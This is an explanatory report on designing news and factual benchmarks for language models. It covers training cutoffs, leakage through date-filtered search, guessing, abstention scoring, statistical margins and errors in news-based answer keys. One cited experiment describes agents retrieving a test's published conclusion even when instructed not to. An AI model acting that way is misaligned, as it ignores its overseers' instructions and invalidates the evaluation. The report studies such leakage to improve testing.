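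Zhang and colleagues read correct offline answers and found that models sometimes reached them by reasoning. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats. GPT-5.2 and several other models correctly guessed the CIA, based on its long history of covert operations abroad.

An older model's score supports this explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and the questions are about events in November and December, so its original training can't have included reports of them. GPT-4.1 still got 14% right. GPT-5.2's extra 7.5 points could come from better reasoning, more recent background knowledge or a few leaks.

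Lai and Huang (2026) found lower rates in *FutureBench*. They asked six models 1,802 questions from entries about events after the models' cutoffs. Without any source text, the models got 1.3% to 10.0% right. Lai and Huang prompted the models to abstain if they didn't know the answer, which probably prevented some lucky guesses.

Guessing works much better when there are only a few possible answers. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Yet where a paper had found an effect, the model matched the effect's direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. Researchers often study links they already suspect, so the question itself probably hints at the result.

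VERITAS has the same weakness. Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search on claims from the first quarter of 2026, about a year after Gemini 3 Flash's stated cutoff. Gemini 3 Flash put 81.4% of the claims in the right category (positive, negative or uncertain). Giving the same verdict every time would be right about 50% of the time, since half the claims are true. The models could also see any attached pictures or videos, which may have helped.

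### What happens to scores at the cutoff

Prior knowledge still helps a great deal on VERITAS. Rothermel and colleagues also gave eight models 2,500 claims from 2020 to early 2026, again without search. They measured mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's score for a claim and the answer key's, both on a scale from −1 to +1. The models' average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before their cutoffs to more than 0.8 on later claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. A model that always answered 0, for "uncertain", would have an error of at most 1.

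The error also rose for claims without pictures or videos, so the growing share of video claims doesn't explain the change. Rothermel and colleagues conclude that only the newest quarter is generally suitable for testing.

Other studies have found smaller drops or none. He and colleagues cite work by Quelle and Bovet (2024), who found no abrupt drop at the cutoff, and by Fontana and colleagues (2025), who found one only for claims labelled real. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on earlier periods and 72.8% on later ones, a difference well within the margin of error. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, however, performance without search did drop after the cutoff.

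These findings don't necessarily conflict. Comparing scores across question dates mixes the effect of a model's memory with the effects of changes in the questions' topics and difficulty. Models also have little information about the last months before their cutoffs, which can turn a sharp drop into a gradual one. And if a model guesses equally well on old and new questions, its score won't drop, however little it has memorised.

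### Other ways in which a new question is already known

An article can be published long after the facts it reports. One FutureBench question comes from an entry for April 2026 but is about the office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another is about how long Boko Haram's insurgency in Borno State had lasted by April 2026, which a model can calculate if it has learned when the insurgency began. A third is about when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, which was on October 14, 2025, a date the company had announced long in advance.

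Scientific papers often circulate before a journal publishes them. Li, Karim and Gensbigler excluded 95 candidate papers because earlier versions were already online. New values from a familiar series, such as monthly inflation, are also partly predictable.

Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a tester uses the question in 2025 because its answer is already known, a model can deduce that the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Events that happened also get more news coverage than events that didn't, which can bias yes-or-no questions generated from news. On one set of these questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

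The stated cutoff may be too early. FinCutBench put the end of GPT-6 Astra's knowledge at least a month after its official cutoff, and developers may collect user feedback for training after the main data ends. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no known meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

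Developers can also add information after training. The Claude app's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. A company could also change the model behind a name, although Paleka and colleagues find that the vast majority of companies give each version fixed parameters. A tester should record the exact version. Lai and Huang didn't keep that information and acknowledge that changes by the providers may have affected their later runs.

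One way to separate recall from inference is to ask the model what its answer is based on. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged 800 false claims about events after its cutoff and classified the basis for each judgement as specific facts, general knowledge, a familiar conspiracy pattern or nothing reliable. This is a useful first check, but GPT-4o's two answers about Biden and Xi are a reason not to depend on a model's account of its own knowledge.

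### Leaks through search

With web access, a model may find the test itself, or a fact-checker's verdict on the exact claim. Li, Karim and Gensbigler cite an experiment in which agents retrieved the published conclusion "even when instructed not to". Finding a later news report is fine if the tester wants to know how well a model searches, but it is a leak if the model should use only what people knew on an earlier date, as in forecasting.

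Testers often try to enforce such a date with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They set the filter to return only pages from before each question opened, and had a model check the pages for later information. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

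They describe four causes:

- Publishers update old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show new headlines. A 2016 article had a link to a story about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates can be wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Missing events are informative. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that lists no war suggests that there wasn't one.

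The ranking of search results can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because of its later fame.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents a way to measure how much leaked information affects a forecast. The model gives a prediction and its reasons. A program then splits the reasons into single statements and looks for dated sources to establish when each one first became public. A statement is leaked if it became public after the date the model was supposed to respect.

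The program also estimates each statement's influence. It reruns the model with different subsets of the statements and calculates how much the prediction changes, on average, when it adds a particular one. This average is called a Shapley value, after a method in game theory for dividing credit among players. The final measure is

leakage rate = (total influence of leaked statements) / (total influence of all statements)

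where influence counts as positive whichever way it moves the prediction. If three statements have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is leaked, the rate is 30%.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie tested three models on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the range of leakage rates across the models:

| Method | Outcomes before the cutoffs | Outcomes after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
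| Instruction to respect the date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Date-filtered search, with leaked statements removed | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

If their stated cutoffs are right, the models can't have learned the later outcomes in training, so nearly all of the 16.7% to 18.5% must have come from search. Leakage was much worse on a harder task, which was to rank shares by their returns in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic using only information from before December 2019. Qwen3.5-35B had a leakage rate of 73.3% with date-filtered search.

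The method examines only the reasons a model writes down, so it would miss any case where the model uses a remembered outcome without mentioning it. The rates in the last row are low partly because that system uses much the same checks to remove statements as are used to measure leakage.

### Safeguards, from weakest to strongest

| Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore anything after a certain date | The model may use later knowledge anyway |
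| Filter search results by date | Updated pages, sidebars and wrong dates |
| Use only events after the stated cutoff | The real cutoff may be later, and search can still leak |
| Use only events after the model's release | Later updates to the model or its system prompt, and leaks through search |
| Also limit search to copies of pages saved before the relevant date | A present-day search engine may still influence the ranking |
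| Run the question before its source is published | The fact may be public somewhere else |

None of these safeguards prevents guessing. A tester can measure it by also running every question closed-book, ideally on at least one model released before the event. Removing the questions that one model can guess is not enough. Li, Karim and Gensbigler used GPT-6 Sol to screen out predictable findings, but GPT-6 Astra still passed 50.7% of the remaining 25 tasks without any data. Screening also disadvantages the model used for it, because it removes questions that model would have got right.

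The strongest safeguard, which comes from forecasting, is to collect predictions first and then wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard. ForecastBench works this way, with new sets of questions every two weeks. A factual test can similarly collect a model's answers after an event has happened but before anyone has reported it.

In the Harlow Bend example, the reporter could share her article on Tuesday night, and the tester could run the models before it goes online at 7:40 the next morning. A question about the number of corroded hangers would be a poor choice, because the city posted the inspection report a week earlier. A question about the warning that a manager ignored in 2024 would be better, since only the reporter and her sources know about it. A model that answers it correctly before publication has almost certainly guessed. To test whether models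 can find or read the story, the tester would have to ask the question again after publication, or supply the article.

### Sending a question discloses it

When a tester sends a question to a model on a company's servers, the company may keep the text and, depending on its terms, use it for training. Even without the answer, a question can reveal that something happened, such as a vote to close a bridge. In the source-given setting, the tester also sends the document that contains the answer.

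Using a company's model to write and mark questions can disclose even more to that company. LiveNewsBench uses OpenAI models to write its questions and mark the replies, so OpenAI's servers process the whole test before its release. OpenAI also makes several of the models being tested. It may not train on the questions, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

This is more serious with an unpublished article, because the newspaper would be giving its story to another company. A tester can avoid the problem by running downloadable models, including the one that marks the answers, on its own computers. For closed models, the tester has to rely on an agreement that the company won't store the questions or train on them. Sending each question as close to publication as possible also helps.

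### How long a question stays usable

A question stops being unseen at different times for different models. A fact from July 2026 will remain new to GPT-6 Astra, whose stated cutoff is April 30, as long as OpenAI doesn't update the model, but it may already be in the next model's training data. This makes models hard to compare, and *WorldReasoner* reports that those with recent cutoffs can look artificially strong unless the tester removes questions that fall within their training period.

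A question may remain useful for testing the newest models for only a few months. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, and Li, Karim and Gensbigler had published results for it by October. They used papers from July to September and note that their tasks will expire once models' cutoffs pass September. LiveNewsBench and VERITAS both plan quarterly updates, which is about the slowest schedule that would keep up.

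When models can search the web, the tester should stop using a question once its answer key is online, whatever the models' training cutoffs. If a model may use only information from before a set date, leaks of later information also become more common as pages change. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 and on 27% of those for questions from 2025.

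Expired questions can still measure what newer models have learned about the events they cover. Lai and Huang recommend keeping each old set, running it again on new models, and reporting the results separately from those on new questions.

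## What does a score on fresh questions measure?

A model has no stored knowledge of an event that happened after its training, so its score on questions about that event is no evidence of how accurate its stored knowledge is. This is the central difficulty with building factual tests from new sources. Using them prevents contamination, but it also prevents a closed-book test from measuring stored knowledge, which is usually what testers want it to do. Expired questions can test what a newer model has learned.

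What the score does measure depends on how the tester runs the question. Take the Harlow Bend footbridge, where engineers had rated 11 of the 34 hangers as severely corroded:

| How the tester asks | Best response | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | "I don't know" | Whether the model abstains or guesses |
| With the inspection report supplied | 11 | Whether the model reads the document faithfully |
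| With web search | 11, after finding the report | Whether the model finds a good source and judges it correctly |
| Closed-book, to a model trained a year later | 11, or "I don't know" | What the later model absorbed in training |

The last row covers asking the same question again later, the rerun that Lai and Huang recommend. Li and colleagues also suggest using OKBench to monitor how up to date models' knowledge is. The later score first has to be corrected for guessing. If models from before the event get 10% right and a later model gets 46%, the later model has learned roughly (46 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 40%, of the answers that models couldn't get by guessing.

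Of the four scores, only the delayed one tests stored knowledge, and it has two weaknesses. If the tester has published the question with its answer, the later model may have trained on both. And a low score may only mean that the event, such as the closure of a small town's footbridge, was mentioned too rarely for a model to learn it.

### With and without the article

OKBench compares the first two settings. Li and colleagues gave 26 models the 2,350 four-option questions from March 22, 2025, first without and then with the article each question was based on. Without the article, scores ranged from 26.6% (Llama 3.2 1B) to 60.0% (GPT-4o). With it, every model except the three smallest scored above 90%, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 97.3%.

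GPT-4o's 60% is surprisingly high for news it can't have read. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score on four-option questions is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 60% would then mean that GPT-4o knew 47% of the answers. Some of the questions weren't really new, as the students' check found, and others were about stories, such as elections, that had been running for months. Ruling out implausible options probably explains much of the rest.

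The students who checked the answer key also guessed before they read the articles, and they got only 10 of 100 right. That is well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, presumably because the students could choose "I do not know", but Li and colleagues take it as confirmation that prior knowledge isn't enough. The models were instructed to give the most accurate answer. A closed-book score on multiple-choice news questions therefore depends heavily on whether the test allows abstention.

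When models are given the article, their scores are too close together to rank most of them. The test identifies models that are too small to read a news story (those with a billion parameters or fewer scored 55% to 59%), but the other 23 scored within about seven points of each other. GAVEL showed with court files that long documents are harder, so a tester who wants to measure how faithfully current models read should probably use long documents.

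Li and colleagues also tried a middle case, in which a search program picked the articles. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.8% when it had the right article, 93.5% when a simple keyword search supplied three passages from that day's news, and 57.5% when a neural search method supplied one passage from ten days of news. The questions may have been unusually easy for keyword search, because GPT-4.1 wrote them from the articles and often kept their names and phrases.

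### With search, the tool can matter as much as the model

On the open web, the differences are larger. For LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues put 13 models into one shared search program, which allowed up to five searches and five page visits per question. On the 200 human-approved questions about November and December 2025, scores ran from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode. The researchers then tried two models with their developers' own search services:

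| Model | Shared search program | Developer's search service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 40.0% |

Claude is ahead by 8 points in one column and behind by 50 in the other. Zhang and colleagues didn't control how many searches the developers' services made, and they can only speculate about the cause.

Some low scores have little to do with a model's ability to find or judge news. Kimi K2 Thinking, which got 48%, wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for the leading models. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got 20% with a limit of one search and 79% with a limit of three, partly because it exceeded the tighter limit, which the program counted as a failure.

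Allowing more searches didn't reliably raise scores either. All nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested at different search limits did better with seven searches than with one, but Claude fell from 82% with five to 67% with seven. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% with three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven. These swings suggest that a single run in one configuration is a poor basis for ranking models that are ten points apart.

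A test from February 2026 gave much higher scores. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 five-option questions over 14 days, each based on a BBC News story from the same day. All six used their developers' own search:

| Chatbot | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
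| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% on the BBC questions and 60.5% in LiveNewsBench's standard configuration, a difference too large for two months of improvement to explain. The BBC questions were easier in several ways. Each needed only one article, from a site that search engines index very well, and the answer was always among the five options. When the researchers turned search off, the models still got 51% to 61%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. On one day in April, the researchers ran the questions without options, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average.

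Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the errors to retrieval: the chatbot found the wrong source or missed the relevant content. Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. In Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often reported different details. Access to the BBC's pages could also raise a chatbot's score, so part of the ranking may reflect which developers had permission to collect articles.

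Judgement matters more when a question has a false premise, as a quarter of FreshQA's do. Suzgun and colleagues created such questions by altering details of real stories. Models' accuracy was 88–96% on the sound questions but 19–70% on the altered ones. One model accepted the false detail 64% of the time, the highest rate. The model that detected the most false details, 80%, came second in accuracy. The most accurate model detected only 59% but found the right information more often.

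A question about one detail also leaves most of a chatbot's answer unchecked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They concluded that AI "routinely misrepresents" it. This finding is compatible with a score above 90% on multiple-choice questions, because an answer can contain the right number but attribute it to the wrong person or leave out essential context.

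Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and current models would probably score higher. The gaps between different search tools, and between different question formats, are likely to remain even as scores change.

### Knowing when to look something up

A model with a search tool first has to decide whether to use it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this decision in five commercial models with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about facts the models should look up, taken from news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025. The other half were general questions that any of the models could answer from stored knowledge. Every question also had the option "Not enough information to answer".

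GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Both got 83% of the news questions right. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right, so its search tool worked well. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information" without searching.

The researchers combine these outcomes in a net awareness score. In its simpler form, for news questions with search available, this is

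(searched and right − didn't search and wrong or abstained) / (all news questions)

Mistral Small gets (38 − 110) / 191 = −0.38, and GPT-5 mini gets (154 − 6) / 200 = 0.74. The full version also uses another language model to judge the reasons given for correct answers, which lowers the scores to −0.51 and 0.72. Abstention counts as a failure here because the model could have searched.

Part of this apparent self-knowledge is a reaction to how the questions are worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", while only one of the 200 general questions did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a cue and 82% of those without. Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%, respectively.

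This is a problem for test makers, who need dates to make questions unambiguous. "On December 1, 2026" makes clear which council vote the question is about, but it also shows that the event is recent. Test makers could put dates in the general questions too, so that a date no longer reveals which kind of question it is.

The results describe particular products, each tested once per question in late 2025. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also found faults in their own setup. The program recorded a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash on every question, whether or not the model had searched, and GPT-5 mini never received the instruction given to the other models to discourage unnecessary searches.

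### What should "I don't know" be worth?

The same 200 news questions show how much the scoring rule matters when models have no search. A common rule gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty *c* for a wrong answer. If a model thinks its answer has a probability *p* of being right, it gains on average by answering when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

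If a correct answer earns one point and a skipped question earns none, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure under a one-point penalty for wrong answers, or more than 75% sure under a three-point penalty. On a four-option question, a blind guess scores zero on average when the penalty is a third of a point.

The table applies two of these penalties to the five models. The counts are calculated from the rates that Pathirage and Srijomkwan report. Mistral Small has 199 questions because one run failed.

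| Model, without search | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points with *c* = 1 | Points with *c* = 3 | Wrong as a share of wrong and abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 78 | 35 | 86 | 43 | −27 | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73 | 28 | 99 | 45 | −11 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 19 | 118 | 44 | 6 | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47 | 13 | 140 | 34 | 8 | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37 | 10 | 153 | 27 | 7 | 6% |

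Mistral Small has the most right answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has the fewest. A one-point penalty for wrong answers puts the top three almost level, and a three-point penalty moves Mistral Small to last place. The right penalty depends on the purpose. A three-point penalty suits a user who would act on a wrong answer, such as a lawyer checking a deadline, while a quiz player might prefer no penalty. The models weren't told about either penalty, so the table reflects how readily they answer by default. A fair test would state the penalty in the prompt so that models could adjust.

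The last column shows how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of, for example, saying it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, publishes a similar figure for its knowledge test AA-Omniscience and calls it the hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Current models therefore differ greatly in how readily they guess.

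These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. Suppose one model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 20. Its rate is 60% (30 of 50). Another gets 400 right, gets 60 wrong and abstains on 540. Its rate is 10% (60 of 600), although it made twice as many errors. A reader therefore needs the accuracy figure as well.

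Fresh questions are well suited to testing abstention, because the tester knows that the model hasn't learned the answer. On an ordinary knowledge test, a model might abstain out of excess caution even though it knows the answer. But a model that always abstained would get a perfect score on fresh closed-book questions, so the test should also include familiar ones. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, none of the models abstained on more than 0.5% of the general questions, so their caution about the news was selective.

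### Asking the same question every day

Most of these tests ask each question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) covers ten weeks of answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. A Turkish news report from the same month, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which probably describes this study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

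The charity's staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. The most serious recurring problem was that chatbots presented outdated information as current, including on people's rights and entitlements. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

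A test that asks each question once can't detect that kind of inconsistency, because it would give about the same score to a chatbot that gets the same 70% of questions right every day and one that has a 70% chance of getting any question right on any day. A fact-checker can list the topics to avoid with the first chatbot, but a user can't rely on any answer from the second, even one that was right yesterday. Daily questions can also show how many days a chatbot takes to give the new answer after a benefit rate or a voting rule changes.

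The cost of this design is narrow coverage. Asking 22 questions on 70 days gives 1,540 answers per chatbot, but the answers to one question tend to resemble each other. If *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question, the answers are worth about

(number of answers) / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

separate questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,540 answers would be worth about 43 questions. Ten weeks of this is good evidence about how steady a chatbot is, and weak evidence about how accurate it is on British public affairs in general.

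Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises an auditable test with full results, and the October report includes the questions and the charity's own answers. Readers can therefore check the marking, but the published answers can also leak, so future rounds will need at least some new questions.

Full Fact had earlier tried something closer to a fresh-source test. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a viral claim just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again afterwards. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, several models said that a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, and all of them corrected themselves after the fact-check came out. But two Gemini models went on describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

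The first answer tests whether a model can assess a claim before anyone has published a verdict, and the second tests whether it can find and use the verdict. A test run only after publication would measure only the second ability. Full Fact's account doesn't give the total number of answers, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate.

Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that most people don't use them through developer access. It also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The objection about access is reasonable, given how much LiveNewsBench scores changed with the search tool. The retest is weaker evidence, because Google ran it after Full Fact contacted the company, when many of the fact-checks were probably already online.

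### How many questions are enough?

Even a perfectly designed test samples only a few of the questions that someone could have asked about a month's news. For a score *p* on *n* separate questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Score | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±6.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 80% | ±5.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| 90% | ±4.2 points | ±1.9 points |

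Asking five times as many questions cuts the margin by a little more than half. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. OKBench writes five questions about each article, so its 2,350 questions come from about 470 articles. A model that can't find or understand an article may get all five questions wrong, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives.

Suppose model A gets 164 of 200 questions right and model B gets 152, a lead of six percentage points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of ±8 points on that lead, so A might not be better. When both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison, which leaves out every question that both got right or both got wrong, is usually more precise.

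Now suppose the models disagreed on only 20 questions, with A right on 16 and B right on 4. With *a* and *b* for those two counts, the margin is

1.96 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

or ±4.3 points, and A's lead is statistically significant. If they had disagreed on 60 questions, 36 to 24, the lead would still be six points but the margin would be ±7.5. Pairing helps most when the models tend to fail on the same questions. Testers should therefore publish each model's result on every question, because nobody can calculate this from the totals.

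In the BBC test, Gemini 3 Flash led Grok 4 by 0.6 points on 2,100 questions. The margin of error on that lead is about ±1.3 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, and Suzgun and colleagues warn that this could have helped it slightly.

A statistically significant lead can come from a small part of a test. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards that average scores over several tasks or datasets. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the better average failed at least one of three further checks: whether its lead was large relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of them, and whether it would stay ahead if a fifth of them were removed. A fresh-source test could apply the same checks to its languages, topics or types of source. A chatbot that leads only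 because of its Hindi answers is a good choice for Hindi speakers but may not be for other users.

### Can one month be compared with the next?

NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, runs a monthly test of how often ten leading chatbots repeat false claims about the news. The average rate was 35% in its September 2025 report, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots may have got worse, but the false claims in circulation had also changed, and some may have been harder to recognise.

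Sampling error alone makes it difficult to compare scores between months. Each month has different questions, so results can't be paired question by question. At a score of 80%, the margin on a change between months is about ±7.8 points with 200 questions each month and ±3.5 with 1,000. A tester with 200 questions could easily report a rise of five points when nothing had changed.

The mix of news also shifts. In the BBC test, a sixth of the questions were in Hindi, where the average score was 79%. The other languages averaged about 90%, which made the overall average about 88%. If half of the next month's questions were in Hindi, the average would fall to 84.5% even if no chatbot had changed. An election or a war can similarly change the mix of topics. Testers can correct for this by fixing the share of each language, topic and type of source in advance. But that doesn't help when the news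 within a category gets harder, such as when a month's court rulings depend on unusually complicated settlements.

One way to estimate that change is to run the same older model on every month's questions as a reference. Suppose the reference gets 60% in January and 54% in June, while a newer model gets 80% both times. The newer model's lead has grown from 20 to 26 points, which suggests that it improved and that its score stayed flat because the questions got harder. If the two models' results differ on 30% of the questions, the margin of error on the change in the lead is about ±10 points with 200 questions a month and ±4 with 1,000.

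The larger problem is that the reference model becomes more out of date every month. By June, its information about who leads a country or which companies have merged may be wrong, so its guesses are worse and its searches use the wrong names. Its score then falls even if the questions are no harder, which makes the newer model appear to have improved more than it did. If ageing caused four of the six points the reference model lost, the newer model's real gain would be two points.

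A model's age matters least when the tester supplies the source, since it contains most of what the model needs. Age matters more in closed-book tests, where good guesses depend on recent background. It may also affect search. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, abstained after searching for news from November 2025, it mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date among its reasons in 31 of 79 cases. However, Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that the search results never reached its final answer, so the cause may be a fault in their program rather than the model's age.

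Several reference models of different ages would help to separate the two effects. If all their scores fall by the same amount, the questions have probably become harder. If the oldest model's score falls most, ageing is the more likely cause. FinCutBench used four older models in a similar way and found that later finance questions were only slightly harder. The references should be downloadable models, because a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. When a reference becomes too old, the tester can run its replacement alongside it for a few months to link the two series of scores.

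In search tests, even a downloaded model depends on a live search engine, which changes constantly. The better approach is to rerun last season's leading chatbots on this month's questions for as long as their developers offer them. Old and new products are then tested on the same day, with the same news and web, so the tester can compare them question by question.

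## How often is the source itself wrong?

A margin of error accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not for mistakes in the answer key. A key taken from news reports will contain mistakes, because people who appear in newspaper stories find factual errors in about half of those stories.

### Asking the people in the story

The usual way to measure news accuracy dates from 1936, when Mitchell Charnley mailed clippings from three Minneapolis newspapers to the people named in them and asked what was wrong. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, published the largest US version in 2005. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that, for the 2005 study, researchers sent 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to a main source in each story with a questionnaire, and 3,287 people (68%) replied.

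The questionnaire separated factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, from subjective ones, such as missing information or a sensational tone. Sources reported factual errors in 48% of the stories and subjective errors in 46.5%. In a blog post, Jonathan Stray puts the share of stories with either kind at 61%. He also reproduces Maier's table of eight surveys since 1936, in which that share ranged from 41% to 61%. When Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey abroad, sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, though only 15% of the Italian sources replied.

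These figures overstate the risk to a test, because a question depends on one detail, not the whole story. The most common factual complaints in the US were misquotation (21% of stories) and a wrong headline (15%), both of which a question writer can mostly avoid. Wrong numbers affected 13% of stories, wrong job titles 8.5%, wrong names 3.4% and wrong dates 2.2%. Together with wrong times, locations, addresses and ages, these four types add up to about 35 errors per 100 stories, counting each type at most once per story. That means about 3.5% of such details are wrong if a story contains ten of them, and under 2% if it contains twenty.

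Sources can also be mistaken about what counts as an error. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) showed reporters at two San Jose newspapers 200 complaints about their stories, and the reporters rejected 78% of the complaints. They accepted 46% of the factual complaints but only 5% of the subjective ones, so factual complaints are a much better guide for a tester. Some of the rejections were probably defensive, since reporters over 35 accepted 40% of complaints and younger ones accepted 14%.

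An Irish study that Porlezza and colleagues cite avoids this dispute because its researchers checked the 54 newspaper items themselves. They found errors in 29, which is close to the US rate, although the sample is small. All of this evidence is old and mostly about printed newspapers, so it gives only a rough idea of the error rate in 2026.

Secondary reports of Maier's survey show how such errors reach an answer key. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) reported that 61% of stories contained "factual inaccuracies", but that figure includes subjective errors. *Did You Know?*, a page on a news literacy website, describes an audit of 122 newspapers, but Maier's own account gives 22. A tester who wrote questions from either page would have recorded a wrong number.

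### Few errors ever get a correction

Maier also followed 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors, and he reports in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that the newspapers published corrections for 23 of them. One reason is that only about one source in ten tells the newspaper. But even though 130 sources said they had done so, only four corrections followed. Slate reported in 2007 that none of the ten newspapers had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. It described most of the errors as minor, such as a wrong age or job title, but such an error matters to a tester who has used that detail as an answer.

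Fact-checkers publish few corrections too. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined all 62 members of a European fact-checking network from January 2024 to mid-October 2025. Nineteen had published no corrections, and the typical member had published fewer than one per 100 fact-checks. A low rate could mean that an organisation makes few mistakes or that it admits few, and the study cannot show which.

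The researchers read 299 of the corrections closely. Most made small updates or fixed typing errors, but 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it. About 37% appeared within 24 hours of the original, while 26% took a week or more, in some cases several months. Anyone maintaining a test like VERITAS, which takes its answers from fact-checks, would therefore need to recheck its sources long after collecting them.

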